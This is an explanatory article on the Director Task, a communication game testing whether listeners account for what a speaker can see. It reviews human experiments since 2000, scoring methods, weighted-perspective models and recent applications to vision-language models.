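# The Director Task as a test of whether AI systems account for what a partner can see

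## How the Director Task works and what it scores

The Director Task is a communication game from experimental psychology. Two partners face each other across a set of objects. The director gives instructions about the objects but cannot see all of them, and the follower, who sees every object, carries the instructions out. Psychologists use the game to test whether followers allow for what the director can see. In 2026, several groups of AI researchers ran versions of it on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that this matters in practice because people increasingly want such models to fetch objects whose names fit only from the speaker's position. A machine that interprets the request from its own viewpoint will sometimes bring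 the wrong object, which the speaker may not have known was there.

*Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) describes the standard example of a trial. An upright grid of 4 × 4 slots stands on a table between the partners. Most slots are open on both sides, but a few have a closed back, so the director cannot see into them. The grid holds three candles of different sizes among other objects, and the smallest is in a closed slot. The director asks the follower to move "the small candle".

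When the director asks for the small candle, he must mean the medium one, because he knows about only the medium and large candles. The smallest is hidden from him, and it is also missing from the photograph he works from, which shows how the objects should end up but leaves the hidden slots blank. A follower who goes by their own view compares all three candles and picks the smallest. That follower understands the word "small" as well as one who picks the medium candle, but applies it to a different set of candles.

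The photograph matters because people often talk about things they cannot see, and a director who had put the third candle into its slot himself might mean that one. The follower can conclude that the director cannot mean a hidden object only if the director does not know what is in the closed slots and the follower knows this. Keysar and colleagues therefore had the partners swap roles for one practice trial, so that each follower saw the grid from the director's side.

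The task also works without size words. Another of their grids had three blocks, in the top row, the second row from the bottom and the bottom row. The block in the bottom row was in a closed slot, which the director can't see into, so "the bottom block" means the one in the second row from the bottom.

### The terms

The objects that both partners can see make up their common ground, which is what both know and know that they share. The objects in the closed slots belong to the follower's privileged ground, which is what only the follower knows. The smallest candle is a hidden competitor, an object that the director cannot see but that fits the director's words at least as well as the intended object does. Choosing it is called an egocentric error because the follower chooses as if the director shared the follower's view. The term does not imply that the follower is selfish. Keysar and colleagues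 also use "egocentric" for a weaker tendency to *consider* objects outside common ground as what the speaker might mean, which a follower can do and still pick the right candle.

Psychologists divide the ability to take another person's visual perspective into two levels. Level 1 is judging what someone can see, and Level 2 is judging how it looks to them. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013) illustrate the difference in *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* with two classic tests for children. Three-year-olds who were shown a card with a cat on their side and a dog on the other could report that the adult opposite saw the dog. But when a picture of a turtle lay flat on the table, the right way up for them, they could not yet report that it was upside down for the adult.

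The candle trial needs only Level 1, since the follower has to know which candles the director sees but not how they look to him. An instruction can easily require Level 2 by accident, though. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example "Can you pass me the jar on the left?" The listener must rule out any jar the speaker cannot see, and must also remember that left and right are reversed for a speaker standing opposite. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) dropped left and right from their instructions for this reason in *Error rate on the director's task*. In pictures of three-dimensional scenes, even "largest" can be ambiguous, because a near block may look bigger than a larger one farther away. Guo and colleagues define the largest block as the cube with the longest edge, and make each cube's edge at least 1.2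 times as long as that of the next smaller cube.

Both levels are part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know, want or believe and to use that understanding. However, in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn against equating a child's Level 2 score with the child's theory of mind as a whole. Researchers also dispute whether adults need theory of mind at all to pass the Director Task.

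On the account that Legg and colleagues use, a follower must infer what the director sees, remember it, and use it to interpret her words. In the candle trial the first two steps are easy, since the closed slots stay in plain view the whole time. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, put most of the difficulty in the last step. In their example, which they explained to some of their participants, a director asks for "the short torch". She does not know the shortest torch exists, so she must mean the middle one, though the follower may be tempted to choose the shortest. A follower may know exactly which torches the director sees and still not reach that conclusion.

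### The control trial

Picking the wrong candle, or picking the right one slowly, does not by itself show that the follower had trouble accounting for the director's view. The follower may have misheard, misjudged the sizes, or needed time to search a crowded grid. A glance at the closed slot is also weak evidence on its own, because people's eyes wander.

Each experimental trial therefore has a matching control trial. The grid and the instruction stay the same, but an irrelevant object replaces the hidden competitor. Keysar and colleagues put a toy monkey where the smallest candle had been. The follower then sees only the two candles that the director sees, so "the small candle" means the medium one from either side of the grid. Wang and colleagues treat the control trial as a baseline because it also requires searching the grid, understanding speech, following an instruction and selecting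 an object. They attribute any additional difficulty in the experimental trial to perspective-taking.

That last inference is slightly hasty, because removing the smallest candle also leaves two candles to compare instead of three, which could account for some of the extra time. Another control keeps the third candle and removes the director. In *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) had participants follow a rule to ignore every slot with a grey background, in displays otherwise like those with a director. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a check for AI models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. Their standard scene has a small, a medium and a large block, with the large one hidden from the director, so "the largest block" means the medium one. In the check, the right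 answer is the largest or smallest block in the model's own view. A model that ignores the director should still get this right, so one that fails probably has trouble with the picture or the instruction.

Most studies with people also include filler trials, whose instructions match only one object from either person's viewpoint. Legg and colleagues gave three instructions for each grid, two of them fillers. Fillers cannot reveal perspective-taking because, as Rubio-Fernández (2016) explains in *The director task*, a follower who defaults to their own view goes undetected unless the two views differ.

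### Correct choices, egocentric errors and other errors

Legg and colleagues classify each response by whether the follower picks the object the director means, the hidden competitor, or something else. The third class is easy to forget, but accuracy can mislead without it.

Two invented followers each do 30 experimental trials with three candles. Both choose the medium candle 18 times, so both are 60% correct. The table compares them with two simple ways of playing badly.

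| Follower | Correct (medium candle) | Egocentric error (smallest, hidden) | Other error (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) | 0 |
| Ben | 18 (60%) | 3 (10%) | 9 (30%) |
| Random choice among the three (expected) | 10 (33%) | 10 (33%) | 10 (33%) |
| Always goes by own view | 0 | 30 (100%) | 0 |

Anna and Ben make different mistakes, but a report that gave only their accuracy would make them look alike. Whenever Anna goes wrong, she takes the smallest candle she can see. She would presumably make no mistakes on control trials, where a monkey replaces that candle. When Ben goes wrong, he mostly hands over the largest candle, which both partners can see and nobody would call small. He would probably keep doing so on control trials.

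A follower who chose at random among three objects would make an egocentric error one time in three. Anna's rate of 40% is not far above that, so on its own it could reflect guessing. Her accuracy rules this out, and so does the pattern of her mistakes. All 12 were choices of the hidden candle. If her errors had fallen at random on the two wrong candles, about half would have been the hidden one, and the chance of all 12 being so would be 1 in 4,096. A low rate of egocentric errors also has to be read alongside accuracy, because a follower who chose at random between the two candles the director can see would never make an egocentric error but would still be wrong half the time.

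The chance rate also depends on the number of objects in the grid. A follower picking blindly from eight objects would choose the hidden competitor one time in eight. The wording of the request also affects the error rate. In the candle trial, the competitor fits the words *better* than the intended object does, which Legg and colleagues call a relational trial. In what they call an ambiguous trial, it fits equally well. For example, the director asks for "the yellow ball" when there are two identical yellow balls, one of them behind a barrier. A follower who ignores the director's view gets every relational trial wrong but only half of the ambiguous ones. An egocentric error rate of 50% therefore means complete neglect of the director's view on ambiguous trials but partial neglect on relational ones, and Legg and colleagues analyse the two kinds separately.

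### Gaze, time and the visibility question

When the follower is a person, researchers can also measure some of what happens before the choice. Keysar and colleagues tracked the follower's eyes from when the director began to say "small candle" until the follower's last look at the right candle before reaching. They counted looks of at least a tenth of a second at the closed slot, added up their length, and timed the first and last looks at the right candle. They also distinguished between trials in which the follower reached for the hidden candle but pulled back and trials in which the follower picked it up. Response time is a coarser measure of this process. Wang and colleagues measured it from the start of the adjective to the first mouse click. A follower who makes no errors but is slower on experimental than on control trials may have considered the hidden competitor and rejected it.

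An AI model has no gaze to track, but researchers can ask it which objects the director can see. Guo and colleagues call the answer the visibility report and count it as correct only if it lists exactly the blocks in the director's view. In principle, the report distinguishes a model that misjudged what the director sees from one that judged it correctly but still chose the hidden block. Studies of people include similar checks, usually outside the scored trials. Before the task began, Dumontheil and colleagues had each participant point out one object that only she could see and one that the director could also see.

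### Who speaks and who listens

In the standard task, the director speaks and has the blocked view. The follower listens, sees everything, and is the one being tested. Names for the follower vary. Keysar and colleagues use "addressee", while *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction* (Brilmayer, Georgis and Schumacher, 2026) uses "matcher". Usually only the follower is a subject. In the original experiments the director was an assistant working from a script, and in many later ones he was a drawn figure with a recorded voice.

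In a reversed version, the tested party speaks and the listener has the blocked view. The two versions are easily confused because the tested party sees more than the partner in both. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) used such a game in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*. The speaker sees four geometrical figures, one of which the listener cannot see, and has to describe one of the other three so that the listener can find it. This tests audience design, which means choosing words to suit what the listener knows and can see. If the figure is a small square and the hidden one is a large square, "the square" is enough, because the listener sees only one square. A speaker who says "the small square" is comparing it with a square the listener cannot see.

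In that case, the mistake may not lead anyone to hand over the wrong object, so researchers score the speaker's words instead of a choice. They look for descriptions that make sense only in relation to the hidden figure. A size word is better evidence than a colour word because, as Rubio-Fernández points out, speakers often mention a colour even when only one object of its kind is in view. After a description like "the small square", the listener still finds the right object, but can also guess that there is a larger square behind the screen. Damen and colleagues copied their design from Kaland and colleagues, who had drawn on an earlier game by Wardlow Lane and colleagues. Listeners in that game earned extra points for making this guess, and speakers were told not to let them.

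## 1964–2003: Adults reach for objects the speaker cannot see

The Director Task developed from referential communication games, in which one person describes something and another has to find it. In 1964, Krauss and Weinheimer used such a game to study how people's phrases for a thing change with repeated use. Krauss and Glucksberg later studied children's communication and described it for general readers in *Social and Nonsocial Speech* (Scientific American, 1977). By social speech they meant speech that takes account of what the other person knows and sees, which children have to learn in addition to the language.

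In the 1977 game, two players sat on opposite sides of a blind and had to put a series of drawings in order by talking. Only the director had the chart that showed the order. Adults, in a line that Rubio-Fernández quotes, "made virtually no errors on their very first try".

We can learn little about perspective-taking from that result, because the game had no hidden drawing that the listener could mistake for the one the director meant. In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), Keysar argued more generally that many experiments that seem to show people using common ground also fit a simpler theory, in which people just use the information they have. To show that common ground matters, an experimenter has to keep the information the same and vary only whether the partners share it.

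### What mutual knowledge requires

The theory that Keysar wanted to test goes back to 1981, when Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, asked what two people must share before one of them can safely say "the candle" or "the movie". In their main example, Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy tonight. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Later Ann sees the correction and recognises his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen the late edition. If she asks him about "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, although both of them know that the film is *Monkey Business* and Ann knows that Bob knows it.

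The reference would be safe from this misunderstanding if Bob also knew that Ann knew. But Clark and Marshall then build a longer story that defeats that condition too, and they can go on doing so indefinitely. Full mutual knowledge of a fact *p* therefore seems to need an endless list:

- A knows that *p*, and B knows that *p*.
- A knows that B knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that *p*.
- A knows that B knows that A knows that *p*, and so on.

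Nobody can check an endless list in the few seconds it takes to choose a phrase. Clark and Marshall propose that people instead look for a single situation that supports the whole list. Suppose that Ann and Bob sit across a table from each other with one candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann only has to assume that Bob is attending at the same moment as she is and reasons as she does. She can then work out any line of the list if she needs it, without going through them all. More formally, a situation G is a basis for mutual knowledge that *p* if both people have reason to believe that G holds, G indicates to both that the other has reason to believe it, and G indicates to both that *p*. For Clark and Marshall, the best basis is physical copresence, in which the two people and the object are openly present together. Earlier talk about the object, or membership of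 a community in which everyone knows of it, can also serve as a basis.

When Ann mentions "the man in the red shirt", Bob has to search his memory for an occasion that connects the man with both Ann and himself. This is harder than just remembering a man in a red shirt. Clark and Marshall complained that most models of comprehension at the time had the listener look up only the man.

In the candle trial, the director and the follower have never openly seen the smallest candle together, so it is not mutually known. If listeners search only what is mutually known, the follower should not consider this candle, which sits in the closed slot. Replacing it with a toy monkey should change neither where the follower looks nor how long the choice takes, and the follower should never reach for that slot. Keysar and colleagues interpret the theory strictly, as claiming that comprehension is restricted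 to mutually known information.

Clark and Marshall's own text is a little looser. They point out that a speaker can ask for the salt before the listener has noticed any, and that the request itself makes him look for it. They also focus mainly on what makes a reference succeed, and say less about where the listener looks along the way. A glance at the hidden candle therefore counts against only the strict reading, but picking the candle up is much harder to explain on either reading.

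### Two experiments in 2000

The followers in Keysar and colleagues' first experiment were 20 native English speakers. Each believed the director had been chosen at random, but he was always the same research assistant. His photographs showed a mirror image of his view, which gave him an excuse for occasionally confusing left and right and helped him pass for an ordinary player. No follower suspected him during the game. Afterwards, the experimenters offered followers money for correctly guessing whether he was part of the study, and two guessed that he was. Excluding those two did not change the pattern of results.

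Each follower saw 12 grids, six in experimental trials and six in control trials, and the two sets were swapped for other followers. The follower could move freely and wore a headband with a small camera that filmed the left eye.

A follower who reached for the smallest candle might have lost track of which slots the director could not see into, rather than failed to use what they knew. Each grid had two to four closed slots, and their positions changed from one grid to the next. For the second experiment, with 40 followers and a new director, the experimenters therefore kept the closed slots in the same places throughout. They also had the followers help set up each grid by putting the hidden objects into the closed slots themselves, so a follower could hardly be unaware of which objects the director could not see.

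| Measure | Exp. 1, experimental | Exp. 1, control | Exp. 2, experimental | Exp. 2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the hidden object, per trial | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Total time spent looking at it | 420 ms | 178 ms | 452 ms | 106 ms |
| Median time until the last look at the right object | 2,767 ms | 2,067 ms | 3,300 ms | 2,600 ms |
| Trials with a reach for the hidden object | 23% | 0% | 20% | one trial |

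In both experiments, followers looked at the closed slot more often when it held a competitor. The paper describes the difference in the first experiment as "almost twice as often", but its reported averages give a ratio of about one and a half, or roughly one extra look for every three trials. In the second experiment the ratio was nearly three to one, but the average was still below one look per trial, so on some experimental trials the follower never looked at the hidden object.

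The competitor also slowed people down. On average, people's last look at the right object before reaching came 1,449 ms later than in control trials in the first experiment and 1,783 ms later in the second. Some very slow trials inflate these averages. The medians differ by 700 ms in both experiments, which is probably a better guide to an ordinary trial.

In the first experiment, followers took 503 ms longer to look at the right candle, and then another 946 ms longer to settle on it. So about two thirds of the delay came after they had seen the candle the director meant. Having a third candle to compare may explain some of this, but not why anyone would reach into the closed slot.

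In the first experiment, followers reached for the hidden object on 23% of the experimental trials. They stopped and corrected themselves on 6%, and took hold of the object and moved it on the other 17%. In the second experiment, they reached for it on 20% of the trials, grabbing it on 15% and only reaching on 5%. Studies of AI models usually record only a final choice, so the most comparable human figures are 17% and 15%.

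In the second experiment, followers had hidden the objects themselves shortly before, so not knowing which objects were hidden cannot explain why they reached for them. The experiment does not show that this extra knowledge had no effect, because the experimenters changed the director and some of the objects too. Handling an object could also keep it fresh in a follower's mind and so make it more tempting.

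### The roll of tape in the bag

In 2003, Keysar, Lin and Barr put the hidden object in a bag. Followers had to rely on what they knew was inside, so a mistake couldn't be blamed on an object that caught their eye. In one trial, the director asked the follower to move "the tape". Both partners could see a cassette tape, while a roll of tape was hidden from the director.

Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, report the error rates from the 2003 study alongside their own. Followers in the 2003 study tried to move the hidden object in 30% of the experimental trials. Each follower had four such trials, and 71% of followers made the mistake at least once and 46% at least twice. Nobody made it in the control condition.

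The 71% of followers who erred at least once is roughly what a 30% error rate per trial would produce. If every follower had an independent 30% chance of erring on each of four trials, 76% would err at least once (1 − 0.7⁴) and 35% at least twice. The real followers were slightly less likely to err at least once and more likely to err at least twice, which hints that some people were more prone to the mistake than others. The 71% figure does not show that seven adults in ten routinely ignore what a speaker can see.

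Error rates in this task also depend partly on the words and objects that the experimenters choose. Hawkins and Goodman repeated the experiment online with 14 pairs, using the 2003 wording and the same critical objects but no bag. Followers chose the hidden object on 43% of experimental trials and 2% of control trials, and all but one did so at least once. Error rates varied widely between objects. Six of the eight followers asked for "the eraser" moved a hidden pencil eraser instead of the whiteboard eraser that both partners could see, but none of the six asked for "the glasses" moved a hidden glasses case instead of the sunglasses. Without the three most difficult sets of objects, the share of followers who made at least one error drops from 93% to 43%.

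### An egocentric first interpretation and a later correction

Keysar and colleagues explain the 2000 results with an "egocentric heuristic". Suppose a friend sits down at your desk and asks to see "this book", meaning the one that lies between you. Your computer monitor hides another book from her. On their account, you may briefly take her to mean the hidden book, then remember that she can't see it and correct yourself, usually before your hand moves. Common ground serves to catch such mistakes, and if the correction is too slow, you pick up the wrong book.

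They also offer reasons why people would work this way. Your own view is immediately available, while working out someone else's takes effort. Speakers usually choose words that suit their listeners, so the first interpretation that comes to mind is usually right, and the speaker can correct you if it isn't. For a mind with limited capacity, the effort saved may outweigh the occasional mistake.

The order of the looks fits this account. On average, followers first looked at the hidden object 584 ms before they first looked at the right one in the first experiment, and 1,487 ms before in the second. But the hidden object was also the better match for the director's words. A listener who considered both the words and the director's view from the start might well look there first too, if they gave the words more weight.

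Followers ultimately moved the hidden object on 17% and 15% of experimental trials. If they had always gone by their own view, they would have moved it on every one, so on most trials they must have used what they knew about the closed slots. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer take such errors to indicate a failure in adults' theory of mind. That fits the trials that went wrong but is too strong as a general account of how adults understand speech. Keysar and colleagues write only that people "occasionally" interpret egocentrically.

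The percentages also don't measure how often people misunderstand each other in daily life. For half of the critical instructions in the first experiment, a hidden object fitted the words better than the intended object did, which presumably happens much less often in ordinary conversation.

The experiments do show that knowing what a speaker can see does not reliably keep listeners from considering objects the speaker cannot see. That is enough to reject the strict version of the mutual knowledge theory. Keysar and colleagues admit that they cannot choose between two replacements. Common ground might only correct the first interpretation after it forms, or it might make hidden objects less likely candidates from the start without excluding them.

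One of their own measurements gives some support to the weaker role for egocentrism. In the five seconds before the critical instruction in the second experiment, followers looked at shared objects more than hidden ones, averaging 0.18 and 0.05 looks respectively. They seem to have been preparing to choose among the objects the director could see. Once the director spoke, however, they looked at both kinds.

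Under Keysar's 1997 rule, a direct test would compare how often followers consider the same competitor when it is hidden from the director and when both partners can see it. If they consider it less often when it is hidden, they are already using common ground. The 2000 experiments lacked that comparison because the competitor was never in an open slot. Other researchers soon argued that listeners do use common ground from the start of interpretation.

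## 2002–2021: When listeners use common ground, and how much weight they give it

Two studies soon made a comparison that the 2000 experiments lacked, between a competitor hidden from the director and one that both partners could see. *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution* (Nadig and Sedivy, 2002) tested five- and six-year-olds, and *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003) tested adults. In both studies, the director's words fitted two objects equally well, and the director could see both objects on some trials but only one on others.

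Hanna and colleagues had a director tell followers, for example, to put the blue circle above "the red triangle" when the followers could see two red triangles. If the director could see both triangles, followers were equally likely to look at either. If he could see only one, they looked more at that one from the earliest moments and chose it faster. They still looked at the hidden triangle more than at an unrelated hidden object. Followers therefore treated a hidden object as a weaker candidate but did not rule it out, one of the two possibilities Keysar and colleagues had left open.

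Nadig and Sedivy found that the children were sensitive to common ground while they were still listening, and that they also took account of their partner's view when they spoke. These results count against the other possibility, that common ground only corrects an egocentric first interpretation. Young children generally have trouble with the late stages of a mental process, so they should have made little use of common ground if it came in only as a late correction.

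These studies supported a rival view, in which listeners combine several cues as they hear each word, including how well an object fits the words and whether the speaker can see it. On this view, listeners don't start with an egocentric stage, but they may still choose a hidden object if the other cues favour it strongly enough.

### The big duck and the big box

The egocentric account could still explain the red triangles. A follower who ignores the director's view would find "the red triangle" ambiguous, because there are two, and might only then think about what the director can see. In a second experiment, Hanna and colleagues had an experimenter describe an object wrongly to the director, and found that followers interpreted the director's words in light of his mistaken belief. But that mistake was also unusual enough to draw attention to what he knew.

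Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, therefore used instructions that had nothing wrong with them. A follower saw a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and heard "pick up the big duck". The full instruction is unambiguous, but for about a third of a second, between the start of "big" and the start of "duck", it could still have referred to the big box.

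People usually call something big to distinguish it from a smaller thing of the same kind. If the director can't see the small box, she sees only one box and has no reason to call it big. A follower who takes this into account can settle on the duck before hearing the noun, while one who goes by their own view sees two pairs and has to wait for the noun.

While still hearing the adjective, the 16 followers favoured the duck over the big box more strongly when the small box was hidden from the director than when she could see it. With the small box hidden, they came to favour the duck about as quickly as when there was no second pair. Only one follower reached for a wrong object in the whole experiment, but the low error rate doesn't measure perspective-taking, because anyone could identify the target from the word "duck".

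Followers also looked more at the hidden object when it was the small box than when it was a bar of soap. Heller and colleagues conclude that people know what is in their privileged ground and keep track of the fact that it is private. The evidence for this difference in looking is much weaker than for the first result. Its F value, which measures how large an effect is relative to the noise, was 4.02 across participants, compared with 12.8 for the first result. With 16 people, a standard two-sided test requires an F value of about 4.5 for significance.

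Followers have good reason to consider objects that only they can see. A director who gives an order usually means something she can see, but when she asks a question, she often wants to know about something she can't. If she asks "What's in the bottom corner?", the follower should think of the closed slot straight away. In *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023) argue that people keep separate representations of their own view and their partner's, and continually compare them. A record of only what the two share would not be enough, because much conversation is about the differences between their views.

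### When the hidden object fits the words better

Followers may use the director's view this early and still reach for the smallest candle, as they did in 2000. Heller and colleagues' explanation is that the smallest candle was the better match for "the small candle", and that fit to the words is usually one of a listener's most reliable cues. In the candle trial, this cue favours the hidden candle, while the director's view favours the medium one. In the duck trial, both cues favour the duck. A listener who weighs the two cues the same way in both experiments could therefore look egocentric in one and considerate in the other.

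In the first experiment of the 2000 study, the hidden object was the better match for only half of the critical instructions, not all of them, as Heller and colleagues write. The 2003 materials were also mixed. Of the eight instructions, reprinted by Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021) in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, three ("bottom block", "large measuring cup" and "small candle") are comparisons that the hidden object clearly fits better. The other five are plain nouns such as "brush" and "mouse", where fit depends on what people normally call things. People are probably more likely to call a pencil eraser "the eraser" than to call a glasses case "the glasses", which would explain why followers in the 2016 repetition were usually misled by the first and never by the second.

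The objection explains these differences between objects well, and it undermines the inference that people must start from their own view. But picking up the smallest candle is still an error, because a follower who fully used the fact that the director had never seen it would not pick it up, however well it fitted the description.

### Barr's reply: before the word and after it

Barr, one of Keysar's co-authors, replied in 2008 in *Pragmatic expectations and linguistic evidence*. He argued that listeners use common ground to *anticipate* what a speaker will mention but do not *integrate* it with the words as they hear them. Before the director speaks, a follower can look at the objects she can see, expecting her to mention one of them. Once she says "candle", however, the follower thinks of every candle, including the hidden one.

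Looks after the word can therefore be misleading. Suppose that just before the word, a follower has a 30% chance of looking at the shared candle and a 10% chance of looking at the hidden one. The word then raises both by 30 points, to 60% and 40%. The shared candle is still ahead, and an experimenter who measured only the later looks might conclude that common ground had shaped how the follower understood the word. But the whole lead was there beforehand, and the word helped both candles equally. (These numbers are invented.)

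This is a serious problem for the red triangles, since followers may have been expecting a shared triangle before they heard anything, but it matters less for the duck. The director could see the duck and the big box in every condition, and the only change was whether she could also see the small box. Before the instruction, the duck received 47% of the looks that went to either the duck or the big box when the director could see the small box, and 44% when she couldn't. So followers were not already favoring the duck in the condition where they later found it sooner.

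Other experiments have produced results that conflict with Barr's. Cane, Ferguson and Apperly (2016) found the reverse of his pattern when followers had no reward and no time pressure. The followers used the director's view when they heard the noun but showed no sign of anticipating the shared object. Sikos, Tomlinson and colleagues (2021), in *What do you know?*, recorded electrical brain responses instead of relying on gaze alone, and interpret them as evidence that listeners use common ground immediately. When people use common ground may well depend on the task, and these results make it hard to maintain that they always begin by ignoring it.

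### Mixing two sets of objects

If listeners use both views at once, the next thing to ask is how much each view counts. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016), in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains*, proposed a model in which the listener interprets the words twice, once against the shared objects and once against all the objects in view, and combines the results. With *w* as the weight on the shared objects, the model can be written as:

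P(object | words) = *w* · P(object | words, shared objects) + (1 − *w*) · P(object | words, all objects)

P(object | words) is the probability that the director means a particular object, given her words. The weight ranges from 0, for a listener who uses only their own view, to 1, for a listener who considers only common ground.

In the candle trial, the shared objects include a medium and a large candle, so "the small candle" means the medium one with probability 1. Among all the objects it means the smallest one with probability 1. With a weight of 0.77, the medium candle gets 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0 = 0.77, and the hidden candle gets 0.77 × 0 + 0.23 × 1 = 0.23, or a 23% chance. The same weight gives different results in other trials:

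| Trial | Hidden object's chance, shared objects only | Hidden object's chance, all objects | Combined, with *w* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The small candle", smallest one hidden | 0 | 1 | 23% |
| "The yellow ball", one of two identical balls hidden | 0 | 0.5 | 11.5% |
| "The small candle", toy monkey in the closed slot | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The weight of 0.77 is an illustration, not a fit to data. It was chosen to match the 23% of trials on which followers reached for the hidden object in the first experiment of 2000. A weight of 0.83 would match the 17% on which they actually moved it. Some weight will match any error rate, so matching one kind of trial is no evidence for the model. The second row is more informative because there the model predicts that the same listener will make half as many errors when the hidden object fits the words only as well as the visible one does. This prediction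 puts the objection about better-fitting competitors into numbers.

These probabilities equal error rates only if followers choose each object with the probability the model assigns it. A follower who always took the most likely object would never pick the hidden candle at any weight above one half. Choices alone also can't show whether a follower weighs both views on every trial or uses only the director's view on 77% of trials and only their own on the rest.

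Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, fitted the model to an earlier experiment in which 76 pairs of people took turns as speaker and listener. Speakers used a size word 98% of the time when both partners could see a big and a small banana, and 8% of the time when there was only one banana. In the critical case, where only the speaker could see the second banana, the rate was 66%. If *a* is the weight on the speaker's own view and 1 − *a* is the weight on the listener's, then 0.66 = 0.98*a* + 0.08(1 − *a*), so *a* is 0.64.

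A weight of 0.27 on the listener's own view and 0.73 on the speaker's best matched where listeners looked. The same people therefore seem to have been more egocentric when they spoke than when they listened. Ryskin and colleagues caution that they estimated the two weights in different ways. The listening estimate also depends on the assumption that the chance of looking at an object equals the chance that the listener takes it to be the one meant, and researchers disagree about how the two are related.

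During the session, the weight people gave to their own view relative to their partner's fell from 0.73 to 0.57 in speaking and from 0.43 to 0.20 in listening. The change in listening is less certain because a direct analysis of the gaze data showed no reliable change over time.

*Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) reported a stricter test. A speaker looked at a screen of pictures, prepared a description and turned away. One picture then changed into another while only the listener was watching, and the speaker gave the description, for example "click on the large bone". This let Barr and colleagues control separately whether the speaker and the listener had seen one or two pairs of objects that differed in size. As with the duck, a listener who has seen one pair can identify the target at the word "large",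 while a listener who has seen two has to wait for the noun.

The weighted model predicts that listeners will be fastest when both partners have seen one pair, slowest when both have seen two, and somewhere in between when they differ. These are the average response times in the second experiment:

| | Listener sees one pair | Listener sees two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker saw one pair | 963 ms | 1,075 ms |
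| Speaker saw two pairs | 1,088 ms | 1,034 ms |

Listeners were slowest in the two cases where the partners' perspectives differed. No weighting of the two perspectives would produce this result, including relying entirely on one's own view or entirely on common ground. Barr and colleagues suggest that people may hold off interpreting the adjective when they notice such a conflict, or that they cannot process two incompatible perspectives at once. Listeners still chose the correct object on 99.9% of these trials.

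The result does not apply directly to the Director Task, because Barr and colleagues' speaker had an outdated belief about one of the pictures, whereas the candle director knows less than the follower but believes nothing false about the grid. The weighted model may work when a partner lacks knowledge and fail when the partner's beliefs conflict with the listener's. But a model of how listeners weigh two views in general should cover both cases.

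### How much attention the other view is worth

The 2016 model includes a weight but does not explain why it is as large as it is. Hawkins and colleagues propose that people set the weight by comparing how much taking the director's view into account improves their chance of a correct choice with how much effort it requires. In their simulations, the value of a weight *w* is the expected chance of a correct choice minus β · *w*, where β is the effort of giving the other person's view full weight.

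If β is zero, full weight is best. As β rises, the best weight for a listener drops to the point where a little more attention to the partner's view would no longer improve accuracy enough to justify the effort. At β = 0.2, the best weight was 0.51 for listeners and 0.36 for speakers, and at high enough values of β it fell to zero. Nobody has measured β, so the simulations show that partial attention *can* be sensible, but not that the weights people actually use are the best ones for them.

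The benefit also depends on how much the speaker does, which is the division of labour in the paper's title. The listener gains little by working out which slots are closed if the speaker's words already rule out the objects the speaker can't see, but has to do more if the speaker gives only the minimum information.

Speakers do seem to share the work of accounting for differences in what each partner can see. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of asking a friend at a dog park to look out for your dog. Even if you can see only one dog, you might say "the little terrier with the blue collar", because your friend may be able to see others. Their first experiment tested this with 83 pairs who communicated by text about a grid of shapes that differed in colour and texture. On some trials, curtains hid two cells of the grid from the speaker but not from the listener.

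If the target was the only star the speaker could see, for example, "star" was enough to pick it out from everything in view. Yet speakers used 1.3 more words on average when there were curtains, mostly to add the texture and sometimes the colour. They added only 0.6 words when a second object of the same shape was in plain view. The extra words used with curtains were never strictly needed, because the curtains never hid another object of the target's shape, but the speakers couldn't know that.

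People don't always hedge like this. The speakers in Ryskin and colleagues' data also knew that their partner could see an object they could not, but they used a size word for a lone banana only 8% of the time. This may also be reasonable, because an unseen everyday object is unlikely to be another banana, whereas with only four possible shapes, an unseen one could easily be another star.

### What the scripted director leaves out

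In the standard Director Task, the scripted director knows that the follower can see into slots that he can't, but he doesn't add detail to rule out objects that might be there. In their second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues tested whether this matters by repeating the 2003 study online with 116 pairs. Some directors had to use the original wording on the critical trials, while others could write anything except purely spatial directions, such as row and column numbers.

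Followers moved the hidden object on 51% of critical trials when directors used a script and on 20% when they didn't. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the scripted directors were less informative than followers would expect from someone who knows that part of the grid is hidden. Followers also made fewer errors as the game went on, which fits the idea that they learned to expect less help and paid more attention to the director's view.

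When a director writes "whiteboard eraser", the follower can choose correctly without thinking about the closed slots. The drop from 51% to 20% therefore does not mean that followers were better at perspective-taking when directors wrote freely. The decline over time also has a simpler possible explanation. After each mistake, the object went back to its place and the pair had to try again, so followers may have learned that hidden objects were never the answer.

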